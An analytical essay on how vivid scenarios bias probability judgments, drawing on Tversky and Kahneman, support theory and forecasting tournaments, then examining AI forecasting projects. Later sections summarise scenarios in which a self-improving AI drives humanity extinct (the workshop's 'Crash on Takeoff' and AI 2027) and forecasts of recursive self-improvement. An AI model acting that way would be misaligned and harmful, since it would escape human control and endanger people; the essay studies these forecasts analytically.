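In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Under the conjunction rule, both events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events.

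The effect was smaller for a question about oil. The forecasters assigned a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that anyone who reads about such a fall in consumption already thinks of high prices, so mentioning them adds little. Three months earlier, 245 students in British Columbia had answered similar questions. Some estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, while others, asked about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, put it at 3.1 percent.

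The forecasters' estimate for Poland more than tripled, but it rose by only a third of a percentage point. Suppose a vivid story tripled the weight someone gave to a transformed world, from 1 to 3 percent. In the earlier example, with growth of 2.4 percent in the ordinary world and 10 percent in the transformed one, mean growth would rise by 0.15 percentage points and the median by about 0.04. A scenario can therefore be persuasive without visibly changing a growth forecast.

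The Istanbul result can also be explained without anyone having broken the conjunction rule. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland might learn from the question that an invasion was a serious possibility, and reasonably give a higher figure than colleagues who read only about the suspension and never considered that an invasion could lead to it.

In Tversky and Kahneman's other experiments, each person compared both statements, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58 percent chose it. When the second statement was changed to say that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, the error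 rate fell to 29 percent. Each separate fact was as probable as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be after its cause than how likely both are to happen. Someone who thinks an invasion would probably lead to a diplomatic break starts from that high probability and doesn't lower it enough to account for the low probability of an invasion. This is a form of anchoring, and here it raises the estimate.

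In another experiment, students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above drug addiction. The share rose to 50 percent when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader. Clashing details lower the judged probability. Students thought it less probable that a man was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby than that either was true alone.

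People can follow the conjunction rule when they see the logic clearly. Many students chose to bet on a sequence of six die rolls rather than a five-roll sequence contained within it, even for real money, because the longer sequence looked more typical of the die. When 88 other students read an argument for each choice, 76 percent recognised that the shorter sequence must come up whenever the longer one does. A similar argument was much less effective when the question was about a person's character and occupation. For a forecaster, judging a long scenario is probably more like answering that question than betting on dice.

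### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had attributed such effects to explaining the event. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to explain why a psychiatric patient might later commit suicide or help the Peace Corps. People who explained an event then thought it more likely, though they knew it was hypothetical. Carroll asked some of the students to explain the result as well as imagine it, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

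Carroll also asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. The missing effect on records matters for economic forecasts because a growth rate is more like a season record than a single memorable event. But this was one measure in a small experiment, and the lack of an effect may have been due to chance.

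Undramatic possibilities can also seem likelier when they are easier to imagine. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder and a DNA match. They took the defendant's claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. By the same logic, a planner could make an uneventful future seem likelier by describing in detail how it might come about.

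### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

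Support often changes when someone spells out a description, which the theory calls unpacking. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), gives the example of homicide (H), which divides into homicide by an acquaintance (Hₐ) and homicide by a stranger (Hₛ). The theory assumes that:

s(H) ≤ s(Hₐ or Hₛ) ≤ s(Hₐ) + s(Hₛ)

The description "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" covers the same deaths as "homicide", but it usually has more support. It may remind people of cases they had overlooked, or draw their attention to cases they already knew.

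Suppose, for illustration, that a transformed economy has a support of 2 and an ordinary one a support of 8. The judged probability of transformation is then 2/10, or 20 percent. If describing two separate routes to transformation raises its support to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/11, or about 27 percent. If describing several ways for the economy to remain ordinary instead raises the support for that outcome to 12, the judged probability of transformation falls to 2/14, or about 14 percent. A set of scenarios can therefore raise or lower the judged probability of transformation without any change in the evidence about the economy, depending on which outcome it describes in more detail.

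Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among 59 hospital doctors. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 percent, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

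Both groups' answers had to add up to 100 percent, so a forecaster's probabilities can be coherent and still show this effect. The economists in the survey also divided 100 percent among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If the organisers had split rapid progress into three descriptions, the economists might well have given it a higher total probability. The survey did not test this, and its descriptions were much fuller than a doctor's list of diagnoses, which may have made the economists' answers less sensitive to such a split.

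### Probabilities that add up to too much

When people judge each possibility separately, their answers often add up to more than 100 percent. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about one of four outcomes. The average probabilities were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 14% |
| Survival in hospital but death within a year | 26% |
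| Survival for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Survival for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes would happen to the patient, so the estimates should have added up to 100 percent. Each group also overestimated the probability of its outcome compared with the frequencies in medical studies. In this case, focusing on one specific possibility made judgments less accurate as well as inconsistent.

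One possible explanation is that people overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked to judge. To test this, 149 medical students were given a description of the patient. Half estimated the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent, whereas overestimates would have added up to more than 100. People seem instead to neglect unspecified alternatives, which matters less when the only alternative is obvious.

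There are exceptions to support theory's rule that the probabilities people give to two opposite possibilities add up to 100 percent. Later researchers asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100 percent, perhaps because people who know little about either substance are reluctant to endorse any claim about them.

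Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. All but 7 gave the four majors probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. The total was higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which are related to all four majors, than when it was physics or French literature.

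A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose all four subjects have equal support, and w is the share of the other three subjects' support that people count when they think of them only as "some other subject". Each subject then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3w). If w is 1, each gets 25 percent and the total is correct. If w is 0.5, each gets 40 percent and the total is 160 percent. In the full model, w falls as the subject under consideration gains support, because strong support for one subject makes people think less carefully about the others.

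Evidence that fits all four subjects should leave the total of their probabilities unchanged, but here it raises the total. General news of upheaval could have the same effect on scenarios. After news of a new technology, someone who thinks about a boom, a war and a collapse in employment separately might judge each to be more likely, even if the three are mutually exclusive and the news fits them equally well.

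### Experts who were open to many stories

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a forecasting tournament for experts from 1987 to 2003 and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He called experts with one big explanation for events hedgehogs and those who combined many smaller ones foxes. Foxes forecast better, but their openness to different possibilities also made them vulnerable to scenarios. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, the book concludes that open-minded experts risk becoming confused and giving the alternatives probabilities that add up to more than one.

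So the experts who take a story seriously may also be the ones who respond sensibly to evidence. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports how far experts changed their minds when events surprised them, compared with the change required by the odds they had given. Foxes moved about 59 percent of the required distance and hedgehogs 19 percent, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

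For example, suppose a forecaster gives a transformed economy a 20 percent chance and says that a certain event is four times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it is not. If the event happens, the probability should rise to 50 percent. A typical fox would move to about 38 percent and a typical hedgehog to about 26 percent. A forecast can therefore stay conservative even if the forecaster was never shown a historical average, because the forecaster starts from a prior belief and moves too little.

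Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes forecasting by story as thinking through a detailed future, adjusting it until it seems plausible and choosing a probability to match. Tetlock warned that people who forecast this way give vivid stories too much probability. Kokotajlo noticed the problem in his own forecasts while answering a series of questions about causes of human extinction. His probabilities were on course to add up to more than 100 percent, so he lowered all of them to make room for the remaining causes. He would not have noticed without explicit numbers, and if he had stopped after a few causes, he would have remained too confident in those.

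The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. The physicians' four averages then become about 9, 16, 34 and 42 percent. This makes them coherent but assumes that every estimate was too high by the same proportion. If one story was much more vivid than the others, it will probably still have too much weight. The correction can also make the estimates worse if the list omits an important possibility, because it assigns the full 100 percent to the listed futures.

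Tetlock still thought stories could be used to check other stories. He reported some success with accounts of how past events could have turned out differently, which remind people how uncertain the outcome once was. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that teams commonly appoint a "red team" to find arguments against the consensus. Under support theory, this should give the neglected alternatives more support.

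### Anchoring on an irrelevant number

The best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* used a wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman spun it in front of participants and asked what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. Participants first said whether the percentage was above or below the number on the wheel, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. The 55-point difference between the starting numbers thus produced a 20-point difference between the median estimates, about 36 percent as large. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

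People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by much too little.

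The same paper describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that is closer to scenario work. Given a choice of two events to bet on, most participants preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red (a 48 percent chance) to drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red (a 52 percent chance). In each case people seem to have started from the probability of one draw and adjusted too little for the other six.

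A detailed scenario is like drawing seven red marbles in a row from a mostly red bag, since each step may be likely but all of them have to happen. A transformation that could come about in many unlikely ways is more like drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a mostly white bag. Someone who anchors on the probability of single events will overestimate the chance of the scenario and underestimate the chance of the transformation. Anchoring alone could lead the same person to find a dramatic scenario too convincing and to forecast too conservatively.

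Stories and anchors can also affect different answers in the same survey. A detailed description is most likely to affect the probability respondents give to the events it describes, and a historical growth rate their forecast of growth. A respondent might then overestimate the probability of rapid technological progress after reading about it, but still adjust too little from the historical growth rate. These errors would partly cancel in the final forecast, which could look sensible even though both judgments were biased.

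### Telling an anchor from a base rate

Past economic growth is good evidence about future growth, unlike the wheel spin in the experiment on the African share of United Nations membership. Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view, the base rate in comparable cases, and then adjust cautiously for what is special about the case at hand. This looks like anchoring, but the starting number is informative, and the forecaster tries to adjust as much as the other evidence justifies.

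Forecasting from history has often worked. Kokotajlo recounts that in Tetlock's early tournament, simple algorithms that extended existing trends beat all the groups of human experts. People can also give relevant statistics too little weight. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) reviews evidence that people have trouble drawing coherent conclusions from probabilities unless a story comes with them. A forecast near the historical average may therefore come from someone who gave weight to the statistics despite a compelling story.

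An experiment could distinguish anchoring from proper use of base rates by changing the starting number without changing the information. Everyone would receive the same full table of past growth rates. Before forecasting future growth, one group would say whether it will be above or below 1.5 percent, and the other whether it will be above or below 3.5 percent. Both groups would know that a computer had picked these figures at random. Forecasters who use base rates properly would ignore the figures, so the groups' average forecasts would be about equal. If the averages were 2.3 and 2.9 percent, the 0.6-point difference would indicate anchoring equal to 30 percent of the difference between the starting numbers.

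Hiding the historical data from one group would not by itself be enough to test for anchoring. Some people don't know how fast the economy has been growing, so those who saw the figures might forecast differently because they had learned something useful. The random number avoids this problem because it contains no information about growth.

A further experiment could test whether forecasters give history the right weight. Some would see an average growth rate based on five years of data, and others would see the same average based on fifty. If the economy has not changed much, the longer record is better evidence, so good forecasters should stay closer to the average when it covers fifty years. Forecasters who only anchor on the number would stay equally close to it in both cases. People who expect AI to transform the economy would object that fifty years of growth without it are poor evidence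 about growth with it, and a laboratory experiment cannot show whether they are right.

### Training people to use scenarios

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament that tested whether training improves accuracy. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that the project's thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts about over 500 events, ranging from pandemics to changes of political leader.

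The tournament used the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. If such events happen 80 percent of the time, the average score is 0.32, which Kokotajlo places roughly in the middle of the field.

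In the first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to training or to none. Scenario training taught people to:

- make their probabilities add up correctly;
- question their assumptions;
- identify the main causes at work;
- consider the best and worst cases and set a range that should contain the outcome 95 percent of the time;
- avoid correcting too far for their biases.

Probability training taught people to use base rates and comparable cases, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where they existed, and to treat past trends with caution. The project later merged the two courses.

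Training took less than an hour a year and lowered Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training. For a well-calibrated forecaster with a middling score of 0.32, this is like going from being right 80 percent of the time to 82 or 83 percent, with confidence to match. This small gain lasted through all four years. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls this result a rare exception, since there is little evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. Trained volunteers also updated their forecasts more often, which explains some of the improvement but apparently not all.

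The result doesn't show that reading or writing stories makes forecasts more accurate, because scenario training began with the rule that probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, and much of the rest taught people to question stories. Because the project merged the courses, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the later gains. There is some evidence that using base rates helps. When volunteers reported which principles they had used, only comparison with similar cases was associated with significantly better forecasts. Kokotajlo points out that this may be because questions with good comparison cases are easier.

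The tournament also tested the training on a favourable kind of question. Most questions resolved between a month and a year later, and the organisers chose those for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 percent. Volunteers could learn from their mistakes within months. In Tetlock's earlier tournament, experts' accuracy fell toward chance for events five years away. An hour of training might still help someone forecast growth in 2050, because it corrects general errors, but this tournament gives no direct evidence of that.

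## Two worldbuilding projects that added forecasting questions

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a good future with advanced AI. The *Worldbuilding competition* page reports 144 teams from 44 countries. Every team had to describe a world in 2045 where artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work, has existed for at least five years. In that world, the United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, no major war or other global catastrophe has happened, and the future looks bright.

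Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in 2045, and answers to questions such as how their world had avoided an AI arms race. They also made a video, a picture or a piece of music. The organisers told them that a world had to be believable but did not have to be the most probable one.

### Accepting a premise without forecasting it

The timeline had to include one statistic for every year, and the organisers gave "GDP rises by 25%" as an example. In a contest entry, such a figure is at most a forecast conditional on the premises, so an entrant who thought the premises unlikely could include it and still expect ordinary growth.

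Entrants mostly had to explain how the premises could come true. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* describes a world that won second prize for a team from two research centres. In that world, an almost worldwide system called the Cores makes international coordination possible, which explains how the great powers stay at peace. Entrants did not have to say whether anyone will build such a system.

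Some readers of the announcement, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, doubted that the premises could all be true together. One expected AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a complete transformation of the world, so no story that obeyed the rules could seem plausible to that reader. Someone responsible for the rules replied that such a fast transition was not certain. At the time, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave about a 20 percent chance that the transition would take more than 60 months. The rules kept the rest of the world familiar to change one thing at a time, and were not "a claim of maximal probability." The entries' mixture of extraordinary technology and ordinary politics therefore came from the rules and is not evidence of what the entrants expected.

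Another reader showed that even someone who expects explosive growth could accept the premises. On one common definition of a slow transition, world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9 percent a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that time counts as AGI, the world could stay recognisable for six years after AGI, made up of the four years left in the first doubling and the two years of the next. A critic replied that 9 percent growth would itself upset the balance of power. They disagreed partly about how fast AI would improve and partly about which AI counts as AGI.

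A more serious criticism was that the entries could mislead readers. Whether the future goes well depends partly on things nobody can choose, such as how difficult it is to make AI safe. One commenter warned that entrants would set all of these to "easy mode", and compared the contest to asking in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the coming pandemic. Writers would have imagined a less infectious virus and more effective masks. A government that based its plans on those stories might have ordered lockdowns strict enough to damage the economy but too mild to control the disease.

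This can happen even if every entrant is careful. Suppose a forecaster gives a slow transition to advanced AI a 30 percent chance and a fast one 70 percent (these numbers are invented). She thinks a slow transition has a 60 percent chance of ending well and a fast one only 10 percent. The probability of a slow transition that ends well is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent, and the probability of a fast one that ends well is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent. If the future is good, the chance that the transition was slow is therefore 18/25, or 72 percent, even though she thinks a fast transition is more than twice as likely overall. Because the rules required a good future, even a hundred teams agreeing on a slow transition would be no evidence about its speed.

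The commenter suggested that entrants start from a realistic future and describe the actions that would improve it, however difficult. Forecasting questions can help by showing which parts of a story informed people already expect. Two later projects, both called AI Pathways, attached such questions to scenarios. Different people ran the two projects, in different years and with different scenarios.

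### The 2023 workshop

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day meeting of about 20 people, organised by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. The participants were specialists in AI and AI policy, and experienced forecasters whom Metaculus calls Pro Forecasters. The organisers wanted to find the policies that would most reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

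They began with four possible states of the world in 2030. These differed in how fast AI would advance, and so whether one system or several would lead, and in whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. The specialists then named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers and specialists ranked these developments, took the top twenty or so, looked for government policies and agreements between AI companies that might affect them, and wrote questions about both.

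Most of the questions were conditional. Some asked how likely a policy was if a certain event happened first, such as a limit on computing power after an AI accident. Others asked how likely a more distant development was with and without a policy. Teams of specialists, each with at least one Pro Forecaster, answered the questions. Aldred reports the median answers but no probability for any of the four scenarios, so a reader has to infer these probabilities from forecasts of related events.

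| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Related forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | Society enforces a limit on AI, and no system is much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023 | 16% that the United States and China sign a treaty by 2030 requiring openness about large training runs |
| Gatekeeper | An international non-profit controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals | 70% that a for-profit company develops the first transformative AI |
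| Accelerando, Diminuendo | People have handed more and more decisions to AI, and the human population is falling sharply | None that matches closely |
| Crash on Takeoff | An AI that improved itself has driven humanity extinct | 2% that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2030 |

The bottom row is the clearest example. Extinction would kill more than 10 percent of people, so anyone who gives a 2 percent chance to more than 10 percent dying cannot give extinction a higher chance. Crash on Takeoff also includes a year-long training run, a secret project in 2028 and a conflict between two AI systems, so its probability must be lower still. The organisers still had good reason to include it, because they wanted to compare ways of preventing such an outcome.

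The 2 percent forecast is less informative about Accelerando, Diminuendo. A population can fall sharply for a year or two without losing a tenth of its members, and a fall caused by people having fewer children would not count as killing. A forecaster could therefore consistently give that scenario 10 percent and the catastrophe 2 percent.

The forecasts that bear on the two happier scenarios are mostly about politics, where the participants expected little change. They gave a 15 percent chance to limits on computing power by 2027, and a 7 percent chance to required chip updates that track usage by 2028. Forecasters who start from how rarely governments adopt strict new controls would give low numbers like these. The Pause Perdures can still happen without a treaty, since the scenario also allows for other countries preventing China from catching up. Gatekeeper faces a further obstacle, because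 the participants' forecasts imply about a 10 percent chance that a non-profit develops the first transformative AI. They gave for-profit companies 70 percent and divided the rest about equally among non-profits, government projects and nationalised companies. However, a non-profit could also take control of a system that somebody else had built.

### Five or six forecasters

On average, five or six people answered each question, and Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new arguments could easily change them. Aldred does not publish the individual answers, so the median of 2 percent for a global catastrophe may reflect wide agreement or a narrow majority.

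Small groups also make it harder to compare answers. In one forecast, the median number of organisations at the forefront when transformative AI arrives was four, with an upper quartile of seven, so the chance of more than seven was about a quarter at most. In another, the chance of more than ten organisations at the forefront in 2030 was 51 percent without limits on computing power and 68 percent with them. Both forecasts can be right if transformative AI comes after 2030 and only a few companies can still afford to compete when it arrives. One group may also have imagined a more crowded field than the other.

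### What counts as a moderate catastrophe

The participants put the chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030 at 80 percent, and that of a global catastrophe at 2 percent. The definition of a moderate catastrophe includes much milder events than the name suggests. It is a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that leads at least one senior official of a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council to express concern in public. Heads of state and all cabinet members count as senior officials.

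The question sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A fraud that used faked voices to empty thousands of bank accounts might qualify if the British or French finance minister commented on it. The five governments have dozens of ministers who comment on many subjects, so 80 percent may even be low. The forecast is almost no guide to how severe the participants expected the accidents to be.

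They also gave American limits on computing power a 30 percent chance of being in place by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe happened before then, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Several of them argued that a shock could win support for policies that politicians had not previously taken seriously.

These numbers can be checked against the 15 percent chance of limits by 2027. If the limits would normally stay in force once adopted, the chance of having them by 2025 cannot exceed 15 percent. With a probability p of a moderate catastrophe before 2025, that requires:

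p × 30 + (1 − p) × 10 ≤ 15

So p can be at most 25 percent. The participants' forecasts are coherent only if they expected most of the 80 percent risk to fall in the second half of the decade. That is reasonable for a technology that was spreading quickly, but it means the 80 percent was not a forecast of immediate danger.

### Recursive self-improvement at 88 percent

The highest forecasts in the report concern recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better and then uses its new abilities to improve itself again. In Crash on Takeoff, this process leads to extinction within two years. The participants gave it a 90 percent chance if the United States did not restrict how programs call language models, and 67 percent if it did. They gave such restrictions a 7 percent chance by 2027. The mixture formula then gives:

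0.07 × 67 + 0.93 × 90 ≈ 88 percent

A second set of answers is consistent with this. The participants gave a 5 percent chance that these restrictions would be combined with a ban on publishing powerful models. They put the probability of self-improvement at 60 percent under both policies and 90 percent otherwise, which implies an overall probability of 88.5 percent.

The definition of self-improvement again explains much of the gap between the workshop's 88 percent for self-improvement and its 2 percent for a global catastrophe. Participants were thinking of programs such as Auto-GPT, released that spring, which wrap a language model in ordinary code. The wrapper breaks a goal into steps, keeps notes and sends the model one request after another. The question was whether such an agent would improve its own wrapper. An agent that rewrites its note-keeping code so that it forgets less has arguably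 done so, but the language model inside is no more capable than before.

Aldred gives no minimum size or deadline for the improvement. If both forecasts ran to 2030, at most one in 44 of the futures with self-improvement would also contain the global catastrophe. Participants may have expected the gains from better wrappers to run out quickly, or expected people to keep control of the results. Either way, they thought the dramatic-sounding event was likely but would have a small effect, which is one coherent way to combine a striking story with a conservative forecast. A reader who took the 88 percent to refer to the kind of self-improvement in Crash on Takeoff would think the participants had contradicted themselves.

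The gap between 90 and 67 percent may not be the effect of the policy either. A government that restricts language models has probably seen something alarming, so AI may be more advanced in worlds with restrictions. In that case, the restrictions would reduce the chance of self-improvement by more than 23 points. Such a government might also be taking other precautions, which would account for some of the gap. To estimate the policy's effect, participants would have to compare two worlds that are the same until the government acts, and Aldred does not say whether they did.

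### Three questions that have come due

A few of the forecasts can now be evaluated with the same Brier score as in the forecasting tournament. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open-source community produces an equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes | 0.61 |
| Developers must report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Unclear | 1.45 if yes, 0.05 if no |
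| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No | 0.32 |

The first question is the easiest to judge. On an ordinary reading, the answer was yes about two years before the deadline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and R1 did better than the original GPT-4 on common tests of mathematics and programming. A strict judge might object that DeepSeek kept its training data private, or that a single company is not an open-source community.

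President Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required companies to report very large training runs to the American government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a proposed reporting rule. The forecast was badly wrong if a temporary requirement counts, but very good if the requirement had to be in force at the deadline.

In the September 2024 debate, Kamala Harris mentioned winning the AI race in an answer about China, and Donald Trump did not discuss AI. One passing remark from one candidate does not meet the condition, even on a generous reading of "meaningfully".

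The average score is 0.79 if the reporting question resolves yes and 0.32 if it resolves no. Depending on how one reads that single short question, the participants did either much worse or clearly better than someone who answered 50 percent every time. Three questions would be too few to measure calibration even if all the outcomes were clear. Other forecasts are also open to interpretation. Participants gave Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about a 25 percent chance of publicly opposing a race to build AI by 2025, but executives often call for caution while their companies continue to compete.

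The Pause Perdures also tells a fuller story that can be compared with events. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, terrorists use a similar model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans the largest training runs. China is at least five years behind throughout and has not matched even GPT-4 when the pause begins. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, close to the date in the story. Anyone who watched only for that release would have thought the scenario was on course, although DeepSeek had already proved the part about China wrong.

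### The Foresight Institute's two pathways

The second project appeared in August 2025, when the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published two scenarios for 2035 through its Existential Hope programme. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, wrote both scenarios, and revised them over several rounds of comments (elteerkers, 2025, *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI*).

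In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to pursue goals of their own. Society gets many of the benefits people hope for from AGI without building it. The other scenario is named after d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Technology still advances quickly, but many separate groups direct it and prioritise inventions that protect people. The scenario includes a neighbourhood power system that earns money by trading electricity and can disconnect itself when the main grid fails.

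The authors chose these futures because people often mention them but seldom describe them in detail. In a shorter announcement, the Foresight Institute calls the scenarios starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements." The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents them as alternatives to a default race towards AGI. If that race is the default, readers should presumably consider each alternative less likely than the race, and a person could help write either scenario while expecting neither.

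Anton Korinek, who helped build one of the models that predict explosive growth from full automation, also took part in the interviews and feedback for the Tool AI scenario, in which people keep much more of the work. Readers can't tell from either the model or the scenario how likely he thinks full automation is, and the Foresight Institute warns against treating the scenarios as the contributors' own positions.

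Preferences are easy to confuse with forecasts here, but an expert can want the world to delay AGI and still expect companies to go ahead. According to a line from the Tool AI report that a commenter quotes, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. In the same discussion, elteerkers describes this preference as mostly interim, because tools would give society time to prepare for AGI.

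The commenter also questioned particular steps in the d/acc scenario, arguing that batteries are too expensive to store several days of electricity and that growing food in containers under artificial light takes a great deal of energy. If that is right, communities might store energy with pumped water or compressed air instead, and the broader scenario could still work. Decentralised systems costing more than central ones in general would be a bigger problem, because the scenario depends on people choosing decentralised ones for profit.

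### Questions without published answers

Foresight and Metaculus turned key milestones from the scenarios into public forecasting questions and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. According to the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* page, the prize competition ended in November 2025, while the questions stay open until 2030. Most of the answers were still years away when the competition ended, so the organisers could not have based the prizes on accuracy. They rewarded arguments, which can improve a scenario, but this gives forecasters less reason to refine their numerical forecasts.

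Searches found no community forecasts for the Foresight questions, so it is unclear how likely forecasters think the scenarios' milestones are. Even if there were forecasts, there would be some doubt about what kinds of people had made them. During the discussion of the 2022 contest, one commenter argued that people who expect a total transformation have little reason to forecast on sites like Metaculus, because points for accuracy would be worthless afterwards. Another replied that Metaculus users do not have to stake their points, and that its best forecasters know the arguments for transformation well. The first commenter accepted the correction about stakes, but people who expect a transformation still have less incentive to forecast.

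A separate Metaculus question, which may or may not belong to the Foresight set, shows how such a comparison would work. It asks whether American employment in finance and professional services will fall by more than 1 percent in any single month before 2030. In June 2026, its 11 forecasters gave this a 6 percent chance. A worldbuilding prompt from Existential Hope asks writers to imagine a 2035 in which AI is still a tool but automation has "deeply disrupted knowledge work." The forecast and the premise are compatible. Employment could shrink by half a percent every month for four years, a total fall of 21 percent, without meeting the question's condition. The disruption could also come between 2030 and 2035.

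## AI 2027: a dated story and its authors' own probabilities

In April 2025, four months before the Foresight Institute published its two pathways, a small research group called the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*. The scenario describes, mostly month by month, how AI might go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to systems that kill almost everyone in 2030. Unlike the Foresight pathways, it was meant to predict accurately, but its authors' own median dates were later than the dates in the story.

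Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2019 about the dangers of forecasting by story. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style.

### Asking what would happen next

The authors began with the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They developed the story in parallel with supporting forecasts of computing power, security, the goals of AI systems and the speed of progress, so the story isn't simply the output of a model.

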